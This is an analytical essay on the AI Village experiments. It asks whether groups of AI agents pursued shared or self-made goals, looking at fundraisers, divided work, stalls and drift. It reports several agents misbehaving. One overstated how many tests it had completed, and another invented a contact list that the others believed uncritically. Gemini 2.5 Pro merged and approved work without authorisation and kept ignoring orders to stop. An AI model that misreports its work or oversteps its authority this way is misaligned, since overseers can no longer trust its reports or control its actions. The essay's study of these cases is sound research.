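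The next day Tekofsky urged the agents to do more than post links and to "apply all your creativity". According to AI Digest's summary, they then shifted their attention from other AI agents to people. By the end they had a campaign site of 29 pages, two videos, a trivia game about the charity, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. In *New YouTube Video*, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) offered code reviews in exchange for donations.

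Staff had closed the chat to visitors, but people could still influence the campaign in other ways. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do, and suggested that the agents build a game. Minuteandone also complained that the agents' thank-you generator was misleading because the messages didn't really come from them. At least the YouTube channel came partly from a person's advice, although Tekofsky presents the run as a view of the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities".

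The campaign closed on 24 April with $510 from 17 donors. Every.org's listing for Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) shows $505 from 16 supporters. The remaining donor probably gave $5 through DonorDrive, the charity's other donation system, since the agents' tracker combined the totals from both systems.

### Promotion to other AI agents

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the agents in the second run aimed most of their promotion at other AI systems. By 2026 there were websites where agents wrote to one another, including The Colony, which resembles Reddit, and 4claw, which resembles 4chan. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site, 37 writers had produced 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. Claude Opus had written all but 190 of the comments.

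This looks like a strange way to raise money, since AI agents usually have none. One explanation is that contact with other agents had become an end in itself. On 23 March staff had given the agents the goal recorded in AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), and within the week they had joined ClawPrint, 4claw and The Colony. Tekofsky writes that they arrived at the fundraiser fresh from that week and "continued in that spirit", although they had a short period with the goal "Pick your own goal!" before the fundraiser began. If the earlier goal had an effect, it therefore lasted beyond the next change of goal.

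But an agent can keep using the methods it learned for an old goal without still pursuing that goal. The agents still had their accounts on these sites and their notes on how to use them, so posting there took little effort. Staff had also suggested some continued contact. In the kickoff message for the March goal, they asked whether the agents wanted to explore ways for outside agents to reach them after the goal was finished.

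Another possible explanation is the approval rule, which didn't cover messages to AI systems outside the Village. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that several requests were waiting for review, and that the agents were meanwhile using the platforms where they had permission to post, including ClawPrint, The Colony and 4claw. The first day's requests had also been lost because of a technical fault.

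The rule can explain only part of this, because staff introduced the approval tool on Day 378 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was already broadcasting campaign data over a protocol for agents by Day 371. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents turned towards people after staff criticised them, and so after the tool arrived. If the rule had been the main cause, one would expect the agents to have addressed people before the tool arrived and other agents afterwards, unless staff had imposed a similar restriction earlier without the tool. The rule probably prolonged the habit more than it started it.

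Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days of the campaign and also started posting heavily on the agents' message boards. It had not been in the Village in March, so it had no memory of that month's goal. It may have copied the other agents, or it may have chosen the same sites because they needed no approval. Copying would mean that the other agents influenced it, but it wouldn't show that the group wanted an audience of AI agents.

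#### What the ClawPrint comments count

The ClawPrint total depends almost entirely on one agent. Tekofsky calls it only "Opus", but she also credits it with the donation page, which is in Claude Opus 4.6's name. That model has produced huge amounts of material under other goals too. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile of the agent, mentions an online archive with 44,363 "chambers" and 28,200 supposed sudoku completions in one day, and adds that Binksmith eventually told it to stop padding. The agent produces this much whatever the goal or audience, so the group isn't needed to explain the volume of comments.

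The number of comments also overstates how many decisions the agent made. The same profile lists 73,609 computer actions in the agent's 960 hours in the Village. If Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the comments, it posted two and a half times as many comments as it took actions of any kind, so it must have posted them in bulk with a script. A script can post a huge number of comments after very few decisions by the agent. Anyone who measured the agents' aims by counting their messages would conclude that commenting on ClawPrint mattered more than anything else in the fundraiser, which could easily be false.

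#### A poor subgoal or a new end

The promotion reached some people. One donor's note came from an outside Claude Opus 4.6 agent and "his principal Evan", the person it worked for. They thanked the Village for conversations during the March goal, before the fundraiser began. Another donor had helped to verify Gemini's account on Moltbook, another social network for agents. Outreach to agents could therefore help the fundraiser, because agents often have people behind them who can donate. But the note is not evidence that posting thousands of comments helped. ClawPrint had only 36 other writers, and the comments there came to about 5,200 for each of them.

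What the agents wrote also connects the activity to the assigned goal. Tekofsky quotes Claude Sonnet 4.6 urging the users of an agents' message board to put a human life ahead of their debate about pronouns. A group that simply wanted to talk to other agents would have had no need to mention the charity. And at least one agent noticed that the conversations led nowhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw that the agents were talking to themselves in circles, and listed threads in its memory so that it could avoid them. (When it later condensed its notes, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".)

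Most of the promotion to agents was therefore probably a poor subgoal. The agents used channels they already knew, and they changed course when staff pushed them. The change of course is weaker evidence than it seems, since agents with an end of their own might also obey staff. Their behaviour when nobody was steering them would be more informative. The Village's dataset should show whether the four agents sought out other AI systems in the few free days before the fundraiser, and whether they kept posting on ClawPrint after 24 April, when they had no campaign left to promote. If several did both, the case for a new end would be much stronger.

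### Why the money is a weak measure

The second group raised about a quarter as much as the first. The runs differed in more than the models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April–9 May | 2–24 April |
| Hours the Village ran | 66 | 93 |
| Visitors in the chat | Yes | No |
| Approval needed to contact people | No | Yes, at least from Day 378 |
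| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Agents' own target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |

Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a loss of human interest. People who followed the agents were the main source of donations in 2025. A year later, they could no longer chat with the agents, and an AI-run fundraiser was less novel because many people already used agents at work. She considers the newer agents clearly more capable, citing their websites, video and quiz.

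Her explanation is plausible, and the reports from the first week support it, but the donor figures complicate it somewhat. The number of supporters fell by a third, but the average gift also fell, from about $76 to $30, which a loss of donors alone wouldn't explain. (The 26 supporters in 2025 may include someone who gave to both charities, which would make that year's average gift even larger.) People who had spent weeks talking to the agents may have given more generously, or a few large gifts may have raised the first total. With so few donors, either could account for much of the difference. In 2026, for example, the last three donors gave $160, nearly a third of the total.

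Tekofsky's account also omits two things that could have held the second group back. The first is that approvals were slow in 2026, according to AI Digest's summary, whereas in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could send a press release without asking anyone. The second is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had retired in February 2026. It had gathered hundreds of followers on Twitter, while GPT-5.4 barely reached ten. The first run's total may have depended on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's skill with social media, which a model that is stronger in other ways may not have.

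The amount raised doesn't by itself show how well a group of agents pursued its goal, because donations depend on what other people decide. A group could work single-mindedly and raise nothing, or it could collect hundreds of dollars from a page with an appealing story while its agents played games. To use the total as a measure, one would need to know how much a bare donation page would have raised from the same audience with no further work. Staff ran no such comparison, and Tekofsky notes that the original conditions can't be recreated because the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened.

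The agents' responses to obstacles are better evidence. In 2025 they opened a second page for donors who couldn't use the first. In 2026 they raised their aim after a person told them their benchmark was wrong, and they corrected pages after a supporter pointed out mistakes. In each case the agents moved towards the assigned goal or did the assigned work more carefully.

### What went beyond the assignment

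The agents wrote too many comments, addressed the wrong audience and, in 2025, produced documents that nobody used, but these were all poor attempts to carry out the assignment. Two episodes at the end of the second run are harder to explain that way.

Claude Opus 4.7, which joined late, wrote 33 posts about verification, the continuity of an agent's identity and its own retractions. AI Digest's summary treats them as a fresh angle for the campaign, but a reader could follow a discussion of AI identity without learning why Doctors Without Borders needed money. The outside agents had discussed identity at length with the Village in March, before Claude Opus 4.7 joined, so it either picked up the theme from the others or would have written about it anywhere. If the posts had a goal beyond fundraising, the evidence links that goal to only this one agent.

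In the last days, GPT-5.4 went through dozens of campaign pages, changing "are raising money" to "raised money" and marking the site as an archive. No one had asked for this, and it could not bring in more donations. One could call it a small goal of GPT-5.4's own, or just part of finishing a public campaign honestly. Either way, GPT-5.4 did not need the other agents to share the aim and could have done the same work alone.

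## How agents divided the work and what happened when one got stuck

If several agents are pursuing a goal together, they should notice when one of them fails and give its work to another. Agents that merely happen to be working on different things have no reason to do this. A division of work is therefore weak evidence of a shared goal, and how the agents respond when one of them fails is better evidence.

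To assess a role in the log, it helps to know who assigned it, whether it lasted, and whether it complemented or overlapped with the other agents' roles. Agents that take on roles from a kickoff message show only that they can follow instructions. An agent that announces a role on Monday and has forgotten it by Wednesday has only posted a chat message. Two agents doing the same job haven't divided the work, whatever their titles.

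### Roles in the 2025 fundraiser

Staff told the agents to collaborate but didn't tell them how. The agents chose their own roles by splitting the social media platforms among themselves. AI Village's recap describes what several of them ended up doing.

| Agent | What it worked on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Twitter, among much else | Kept a working campaign going |
| o1 | Reddit | Reddit suspended it as a bot |
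| o3 | Images | Made them in Canva and ChatGPT, then had trouble sharing them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Searching and sharing files | Got a banner image to the others through LimeWire, a file-sharing service |
| GPT-4.1 | Several tasks, including a Twitter account | Dropped tasks, misreported other agents' work and wrote documents that nobody used |

o1's role came closest to a real division of labour. It was posting comments on Reddit to collect karma, the points that other users award, because it needed them before it could post directly in the relevant communities. This was slow preparatory work for the shared campaign. Reddit suspended the account before it paid off, and staff then replaced o1 with o3. The new agent tried Reddit too, and Reddit banned it as well.

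o3 spent most of its time making images, which fitted the other agents' work, since they were making memes for one another's accounts. One could read this as the group moving a blocked member to a more useful job. But an agent that has lost its platform has to do something, and o3 could have settled on images without anyone deciding that the campaign needed them. The chat log should show whether another agent asked. The images also had few places to go beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account.

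Elsewhere the roles overlapped. Several agents tracked the donations separately, and GPT-4.1 started creating a Twitter account and gave up, although the team had had one since its first days. Part of the trouble was that, until Day 35 of the 38-day fundraiser, the agents mistakenly thought they were all using the same computer. An agent that believes this may see no need to send files to the others, or may assume they can already see its tracker.

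The abandoned platforms are evidence against a strong shared aim. If the group had wanted an audience on several sites, another agent should have taken over when one failed, but apart from o3's attempt at Reddit, no other agent did. The other agents also kept writing documents and trackers, when some of them would probably have joined the Twitter campaign if the group had chosen to concentrate on what was working.

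### Roles or differences in ability

Much of the pattern could come from what each model was able to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran Twitter and o3 made images because they were able to do those tasks. A year later, Tekofsky found similar differences between model families in a group with none of the same members, and the Claude models were again ahead of the GPT model on marketing. If new agents repeat the pattern without inheriting anyone's role, the models' habits explain it better than an agreement in the group does.

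*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which teams of language models solved mathematics problems with and without instructions that gave each agent a role, such as planner or executor. Every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12 per cent of first rounds with roles and at least 84.6 per cent without them. The roles clearly changed what the agents did, but they may not account for the whole difference, because the instructions without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer. The roles didn't improve the team's first answer. An agent in the Village that calls itself the Reddit ambassador may likewise behave differently without making the group more effective.

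The other reason is that a team can do well with hardly any division of labour. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports on small language models trained to play games together. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if some players keep the environment clean, seven agents split the work without any role labels. Three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. But in the cooking game Overcooked, one agent used about 69 per cent of its choices to load onions and also handled every later step, while its partner waited 72 per cent of the time. The team still scored highly, though the two agents never handed each other anything.

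The fundraiser resembles the cooking game more than Cleanup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, and the total raised doesn't show how little the others added. The comparison is limited because the game agents in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* learned their behaviour from rewards in those games, whereas the Village doesn't train its models. Any roles there have to come from the models' existing abilities, their notes and what they write to one another.

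### Agents that stopped themselves

In the simplest kind of stall, GPT-4o paused itself on successive days of the first fundraiser, for reasons staff couldn't work out. The recap has no record of another agent waking it or taking over its share, but GPT-4o had no settled task for anyone to take over. Staff replaced it with GPT-4.1 within two weeks, so nobody can know whether the group would have adapted. GPT-4.1 got in the other agents' way so much that staff asked it to go to sleep.

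Claude Sonnet 4.5 later stopped early for a more understandable reason. Kozobarich reports that its short sessions kept breaking down, that it promised each time to make progress, and that it then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. An automatic message telling idle agents to continue got it working again, but only after several repetitions.

She also observed that once one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same, so the group spreads the stall instead of making up for it. This is a group process in that it depends on the agents reading one another's messages, but it would be odd to call it a goal. An agent may just take the announcement as evidence that the day's work is done.

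### Gemini 2.5 Pro's "trapped" weeks

An agent can also stall when it mistakes its own errors for a broken system. In the merchandise contest of summer 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with Printful's sign-up form and blamed Firefox's password manager. Over the next two weeks it also reported a "Publish" button that didn't work, a drawing program that opened whenever it tried to proceed, and a home directory it couldn't get into. Most of these problems came from its own misclicks, but AI Digest confirmed in its editor's notes that the software behind the agent's terminal had one real fault.

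On 9 July, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on the website Telegraph. In the message, which Carrigan (2026) quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Gemini blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and asked for human intervention. Gemini had already emailed the Village's help desk and ignored the staff's reply.

The next day two staff members stepped in. One of them, Zak, found that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing the tool that locates buttons on the screen. Gemini could work again after a restart. AI Village's review of 2025 describes two weeks in which Gemini was convinced that it was trapped. The review is right about the belief but exaggerates the obstacle, since Gemini had set up a store 13 days before the contest ended, before it published the plea.

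There is no report of another agent helping Gemini, but that is weak evidence about the group. The agents were competing for the highest profit, so they had no reason to rescue a rival or take over its store.

After the contest, Gemini kept reporting broken interfaces even though staff had shown it the cause. According to the same review, its claims led other agents to doubt their own computers, and they adopted the mistaken diagnosis instead of correcting it. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, written by two outside observers, likewise describes how the two models' ways of engaging with the world can "infect" a multi-agent system.

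#### The rescue in June 2026

A year later, the same model was stuck in a similar belief. It was supposed to spend a week playing a text adventure game, but had instead documented 58 "hostile attacks" on its computer and was trying to publish a manifesto about them. On 22 June 2026, staff moved every agent into one chat room, asked them all to help Gemini, and gave them a way to control its computer remotely (AI Digest, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, 2026, kickoff message).

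Fifteen agents turned up. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and others urged Gemini to test its theory of a hostile adversary before touching the firewall. They suggested fetching a web page and then running a simulated software installation, and both worked. GPT-5.4 separately confirmed that the supposedly blocked download page loaded normally. Gemini retracted its theory, which took nine minutes according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*.

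The agents could find the problem quickly, but they were much worse at sharing a terminal. Several typed into it at once and garbled the commands, and the group divided the work only after these collisions had begun, when Claude Opus 4.7 told everyone except one designated agent to stop typing. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered Gemini its educational games about forty times and continued after several agents had asked it to stop.

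This is good evidence that the agents could help a stuck member, but poor evidence that they wanted to as a group, because helping was the assigned goal. Gemini had been repeating its slogan about an unbroken watch for weeks before staff asked anyone to act, though some agents may not have seen it because the chat was usually split into two rooms. Staff also told the helpers to stick to what they thought was "logical and real", so their frankness is hard to compare with 2025, when other agents had adopted Gemini's doubts. The helpers may have been franker because newer models were harder to persuade or because of the instruction.

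AI Village reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, but Gemini was no better at its work and now blamed bugs instead of an enemy. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile covering events up to November 2026, adds that the retraction "didn't hold for long".

### Files that could not leave one computer

Separate computers cause a different kind of stall, in which an agent can't get work that already exists. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days on one web page, `status_board_v3.html`. According to AI Digest's summary, the first transfer delivered the wrong version. DeepSeek then sent the file in 23 pieces of Base64, an encoding that turns a file into plain text so it can be sent through a chat.

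Gemini 2.5 Pro still couldn't reconstruct the file the next day. It also failed to get the file through email, Google Drive links and two command-line download tools. On 12 December, Gemini 3 Pro posted the file again in 24 pieces, and two hours later Gemini 2.5 Pro had a copy whose digital fingerprint matched the original's.

Two agents helped Gemini without being told to. Staff had told each agent to choose and pursue its own goal that week, so the joint effort went beyond their instructions. But the file served Gemini's project, and the helpers needed no goal of their own beyond answering a colleague. Nobody seems to have tried doing the remaining work on a computer that already had the file. This was an obvious alternative, and a group concerned with the result, not just with Gemini's request, would have had good reason to consider it.

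A similar failure in January 2026 is more informative because the agents had a joint task, building a shared knowledge base. The finished archive was on DeepSeek's machine, which other agents couldn't connect to. DeepSeek can't process images, so it couldn't upload the archive to Google Drive through the website. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* recounts that DeepSeek started posting the archive in twelve pieces, but the chat cut off the first because it was too long. Several agents were ready to decode the archive when the day ended, but it never arrived.

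These agents worked on the obstacle together, trying several routes to the same result, and some prepared for a step that depended on another agent's success. One would expect this from a group that wants the archive published, although publishing it was also their assignment. They didn't apply the lesson of December, when sending more pieces had worked, even though Gemini 3 Pro, which had sent those pieces, was still in the Village.

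Sometimes the agents needed information that none of them had. In August 2025, they lost two days over a Google Form that only o3 could open. A human found the right link, but according to AI Digest's timeline, some agents then discovered that they couldn't type in the form.

### Waiting as an activity

In January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro posted a message every 45 seconds saying that it was waiting. It called this a "critical anti-pattern" and tried to stop by using the pause function.

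The agents had already worked on this problem in the week from 29 September 2025, when staff assigned them to help one another with recurring difficulties. They wrote a mutual-aid playbook, and Gemini went more than 175 minutes without sending a needless message. Two weeks later, Gemini was back in what AI Digest calls a "WAIT → TALK" loop, announcing that it would wait instead of waiting. Either the advice didn't survive in Gemini's notes or it wasn't strong enough to change the habit, and the other agents didn't keep helping with it after the assignment ended.

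During the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 waited by repeatedly searching the Village's history for news. Tekofsky compares this to refreshing a mailbox so that no one assigns you new tasks. Kimi K2.6 soon began waiting too. It may have copied the other agents or already had the habit, and the same is true of its posts on the agents' message boards.

In the other chat room that month, GPT-5 kept announcing for more than eight days that it was about to complete a step in a role-playing game, but didn't do it. The other agents followed its progress anxiously, as AI Digest's summary puts it, and celebrated when the two required files appeared. It never became clear whether GPT-5 had completed the step or the files were a technical artefact.

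#### When waiting is the right thing to do

Agents can help by waiting. In Commons Harvest, another of the games in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, about two agents harvested while the rest held back, which preserved the supply. In June 2026, helpers also contributed when they stopped using Gemini's keyboard.

An agent without a goal may have to wait too. Grok 4.5 joined in July 2026, before staff had assigned it a goal. It searched the Village's history about a dozen times, filed a public request and had DeepSeek email the help desk. AI Digest's *Grok 4.5* quotes a note in which it told itself to wait for a real staff goal and not invent one. This was an ideal opportunity for an agent with a strong tendency to set its own goals, but Grok 4.5 looked for instructions instead.

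GPT-5.6 Luna is harder to classify. Its goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. After six public messages got no reply, it decided to act only on a new, explicit invitation, then waited for weeks. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes it answering the automatic idleness messages by politely explaining why waiting was correct. When Binksmith asked whether this was the best approach, Luna admitted that some of the pauses weren't, promised to prepare more, and kept waiting. Several other agents wrote articles about its silence and its share of the idleness messages, and Luna objected to the articles on privacy grounds.

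In November 2026, the Village was taking a census of the world's AI agents under two joint leads, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, who had put Luna's room on hold. Luna was following a rule in its notes to do nothing until an instruction named it. This period looks much like the earlier weeks when Luna refused to approach anyone. Only the messages show that the leads had asked for the later wait, while Luna had largely imposed the earlier one on itself.

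### Help that nobody assigned

In October 2025, staff asked each agent to build its own personal website. Grok 4 couldn't launch its terminal, got stuck at a CAPTCHA, and then couldn't finish an email asking staff for help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a site for Grok 4 from scratch and put it online.

Claude's help went well beyond its own assignment and made up for another agent's failure. By the last day, all seven agents had websites. Claude's behaviour fits an aim such as "every agent should have a site" better than it fits the instruction to build its own. But a habit of helping whoever is in trouble would have led to the same result, and only one agent helped in this episode. The evidence for a group-level goal would be stronger if several agents had tracked which sites were missing and another had stepped in when Claude was busy.

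Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 began a longer-lasting arrangement in 2026. Gemini was writing a web serial, but its shell, the program through which it typed commands, was broken. So it pasted chapters into the chat, and Claude typeset them, fixed continuity errors and published them. When files vanished, Claude used remote access to read chapters from Gemini's screen. They worked this way for months on several novels and a collection of more than 4,000 poems.

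The roles here complemented each other and lasted, and the division of labour was clearer than any in the first fundraiser. AI Digest calls Claude only a "de facto publisher" in its profile, which suggests that no one appointed it. But the arrangement involved only two agents working on a goal assigned to one of them, and it depended little on the rest of the Village.

Other agents seldom refuse a request for help. According to the same profile, they agreed to 97 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 155 delegation requests and followed through on 86 per cent. The problem seems to be that agents don't notice when one is stuck, or don't think to ask another agent. During the website week, Gemini requested human helpers to deal with a failed document even though six other agents were in the chat. The first session broke down over permissions, the second helper had to leave, and the third solved the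 problem.

Because the agents accepted nearly every request, an agent's help doesn't by itself show whether it was serving a shared goal, a private project or a pointless file transfer.

### Newer models, and what was left to staff

Individual agents became much less likely to give up during 2025. According to AI Village's review, Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finishing 15 chess matches and 18 museum exhibits, compared with 8 of each for Sonnet. In 2026, GPT-5.4 did not pause itself as GPT-4o had, or get stuck in loops as GPT-4.1 had. But agents still often became less effective once they had finished the most obvious tasks, and newer models can also stall, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna did by waiting.

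The newer agents also repaired shared work. During the game project of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote six scenes after finding that the backups contained no usable text. This served the agents' shared goal, but it required only one agent capable of noticing and replacing the missing text. Better models can therefore make a group look more united even if nothing about the group has changed.

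Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed in the Village while its companions improved, which gives a rough way to separate the effect of adding newer models from that of the group learning to manage a weak member. If the group had learned this, we would expect the oldest problems to fade even in the oldest models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to the same loops, and the lasting gains came mostly from adding new models.

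Staff did most of the managing. They replaced agents that stalled, retired those that couldn't use the software or kept misleading the others, sent reminders to idle agents, and organised the week of mutual help and the rescue of Gemini. In the first months, visitors also got agents unstuck; Binksmith says the early models needed "hand-holding to get anywhere". Agents can't replace one another, but they could have reassigned tasks. Each time staff stepped in first, they lost a chance to see whether the agents would do so themselves.

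The November census came closer to letting agents manage one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to add changes to the shared project only with explicit authorisation, but it merged work that nobody had assigned to it and approved a batch of twelve items after checking three. Four of its own proposed changes failed in a row and held up the team, so the project's leadership required it to work with a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, as its reviewer. GPT-6 Astra ordered Gemini 2.5 Pro several times to stop acting without instructions. Each time it promised to obey, but on 21 November its five most recent computer sessions were all labelled "proactive" reviews of other agents' changes.

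## How agents drifted away from assigned goals

Gemini 2.5 Pro's unrequested reviews in the November census are a small example of drift, a gradual move from the assigned goal to some other activity. Drift is more relevant to the question of group goals than a stall is, because an agent that has drifted is still doing something, and that activity could reflect a goal of its own or of the group's. The Village's records show at least four ways agents drift, and each probably needs a different remedy.

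| Route | Main example | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A subgoal becomes the work | Planning documents and trackers | A reminder of the goal |
| A model has a habit | o3 and GPT-5 working on spreadsheets | A different model |
| A false belief spreads | A list of 93 contacts | Evidence that the belief is false |
| Memory keeps an old activity alive | o3's search for a missing spreadsheet | Deleting the notes |

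Real cases often mix these, and none of the four requires the group to want anything.

### Planning documents that replaced the task

A plan is a subgoal that is useful only if somebody carries it out. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues use "intrinsification" for the more worrying possibility that an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective.

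From 18 July to 12 August 2025, the agents' goal, set by staff, was to design a benchmark (a set of tests) for the pursuit of open-ended goals and to test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's timeline, they spent two weeks on elaborate documentation until someone told them to run the tests. They then ran some, which is evidence against intrinsification, since agents that wanted documents for their own sake would have had less reason to move on. But they returned to the goal less fully than the timeline suggests. Claude Opus 4 completed more than 50 tests according to the timeline, but according to AI Village's review of 2025, it had done only a fraction of them when it claimed that number.

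A reminder worked less well in the debate tournament of 1–5 September. The debates took place in the group chat, but the agents prepared for them in Google Docs and missed speaking slots while working on their computers. On the second day Binksmith strongly recommended that they do everything in the chat, but they kept writing the documents, according to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*.

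Staff next asked the agents to run an experiment on human subjects. AI Digest's summary describes a spreadsheet of power calculations, which estimated that the study needed 126 participants. The file went through six versions as the links to it stopped working. The agents still recruited people and collected 39 responses, but only then discovered that they had never implemented the experimental conditions they meant to compare.

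Agents may have drifted into planning simply because a language model can always write another plan, whereas an attempt to recruit a stranger or get past a CAPTCHA may fail. An agent that takes whichever next step looks feasible will pile up plans without particularly wanting them.

### o3, GPT-5 and the spreadsheets

Some agents returned to the same activity whatever the goal was. In its review, AI Village calls o3 and GPT-5 notorious for neglecting assigned goals to work on spreadsheets "for weeks on end". The two had separate memory files, so a habit common to OpenAI's models explains this better than one agent's history. But GPT-5 joined in August 2025, while o3 was still there, and may have picked up some of the behaviour from it.

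o3 also spent weeks looking for a spreadsheet. From 18 to 22 August, when staff had asked the agents to complete as many games as they could, it scrolled through its browser history for the entire week in search of one. A free week followed, and o3 kept looking. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* gives the name of the sheet, presumably the same one, as the "Environment Matrix".

o3 scrolled through Firefox's history for hours, then queried the database in which Firefox stores it. On 27 August it sent the Village's help desk an urgent request to recover the file. Staff replied the next day that the sheet "never existed". o3 then created "Environment Matrix – Reconstructed 2025-08-28" for the team to rebuild from memory. Problems with permissions dragged this out, and GPT-5 helped by discovering that a forced reload of the page could clear some of them.

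This is fairly strong evidence of a self-generated goal. There is no sign that anyone had asked for the sheet, yet o3 kept pursuing it after the assigned goal changed and tried a new method each time one failed. An agent that only wanted to find a lost file should have stopped when staff told it there was no file, but o3 began making one.

The goal seems to have been o3's alone, though. The others helped, as they did with almost any request. During the free week, o3 could also spend its time however it liked, so only the search during the games week departed from an assigned goal.

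Memory could have kept the search going even if o3 had no strong desire to continue. If o3's memory file contained a note that the sheet was missing, that note would have reappeared in the prompt at the start of every session. The Village's dataset should show when the matrix first appeared in o3's notes, and whether o3 had made it up.

### A contact list that did not exist

o3 certainly made up other things. On 16 May 2025 staff had asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts for the event, and they believed it. AI Village puts the cost at more than eight hours of every agent's time. The Village ran for 48 hours on this goal, so the agents lost at least a sixth of it to the list.

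Staff say o3 came to make such claims because it wrote plausible placeholders when it couldn't find real data, then forgot that they were placeholders. They say it also imagined that it had a phone and a budget. They attribute the spread of the belief to sycophancy, because the other agents agreed with o3 when they should have checked.

The agents probably did not change their goal here. If the list had been real, using it would have been an excellent way to bring 100 people to a party. The agents were pursuing the assigned goal in the false belief that the list was real, and they eventually held the event in Dolores Park in San Francisco, with 23 people attending by the staff's count.

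Anyone looking for group-level goals could still mistake this case for one, because four agents spent eight hours on something that no person had given them. We can tell a false belief from a goal by how the agents behave once they learn the truth. o3's reply to the news about the Environment Matrix is evidence of a goal, because the news removed the reason for the search and o3 carried on in another form.

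### Recording bugs, in assigned weeks and free ones

The agents drifted most often into recording supposed faults in the Village's software. In the debate week, they completed ten debates on topics such as universal basic income and autonomous weapons. On 3 September, Binksmith reminded them of the goal and told them that almost all the bugs they had reported in the past were their own misclicks or misunderstandings. Over the last two days, they stopped debating and instead built bug trackers, tested supposed failures and wrote memos to staff.

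The agents could not reproduce 48 per cent of the bugs they tested. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote in the chat that this strongly supported Binksmith's view. But an agent that makes the same misclick twice will "reproduce" a bug that isn't there, and a real fault may come and go, so the figure doesn't measure how many bugs were imaginary. The agents also did the testing themselves. Still, nearly half is a lot for a project meant to prove that the platform was broken.

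It's hard to see how the bug reports could have been a subgoal of the debates, since the agents needed only the chat to debate, and it worked well enough for ten debates and a long discussion of bugs. The agents also still cared who was entitled to instruct them. When an outsider emailed them in Russian telling them to start debating, they checked with Binksmith and refused to act on the message, even though he had assigned them the same task.

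Agents ended up doing the same activity under very different goals. In the table below, the Substack entry comes from Kozobarich and Ophira Horwitz's guest post for AI Digest on the two Gemini models, and the other entries come from AI Digest's summaries.

| Dates (2025) | Staff's goal | What the agents did about bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 August | Free week | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "State of the Platform" reports, and others helped to classify the faults |
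| 1–5 September | Debate tournament | The agents built bug trackers, and Gemini tried repeatedly to file a "State of the Platform" report |
| 8–19 September | Experiment on human subjects | The agents gave failing links the number B-026; on 11 September staff told them to stop documenting bugs |
| 6–10 October | Free week, with bug reports banned | The agents still mistook their own errors for faults |
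| Late in the year | Writing on Substack, a newsletter platform | Gemini 2.5 Pro published 17 posts, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure" |
| 8–12 December | Free week | Both Gemini agents catalogued supposed faults, some of them in an "Atlas of Friction" |

The cause must be something the agents carried from one goal to the next, because a dislike of debating can't explain what they did in August or December, and a free week can't explain what they did in September.

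Memory and habit are both possible explanations for the drift. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the title "State of the Platform" in the August free week and again in the debate week, which suggests that it was continuing a project from its notes. Habit may better explain why Gemini 3 Pro began naming bugs in December, since it joined after mid-November and had at most a few weeks of memories. But it could have learned the practice from Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages, and the records don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

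The belief also spread beyond the Gemini models. In August, several agents reported identical problems at the same time. When o3 shared two screenshots and only one agent could open them, the agents called this undeniable evidence that the platform was failing at random. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe the Claude agents gradually adopting Gemini's jargon and giving up on tasks they could have done. At one point the agents agreed that staff hadn't spoken to them for two months, which was false. The two observers call their post "far from a rigorous or scientific document", but their account of the belief spreading between agents agrees with what staff report.

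### How quickly the Gemini agents stopped

In December, staff asked each agent to pick "something entirely new" for the week. The two Gemini agents instead wrote elaborate classifications of familiar complaints, with names such as "The Toast Blockade" and "The Dock Trap". On 9 December, about seven hours into the week's 20, Binksmith told the agents that unexpected behaviour nearly always came from their own wrong inputs, and that the two Gemini models were particularly prone to misreading their mistakes.

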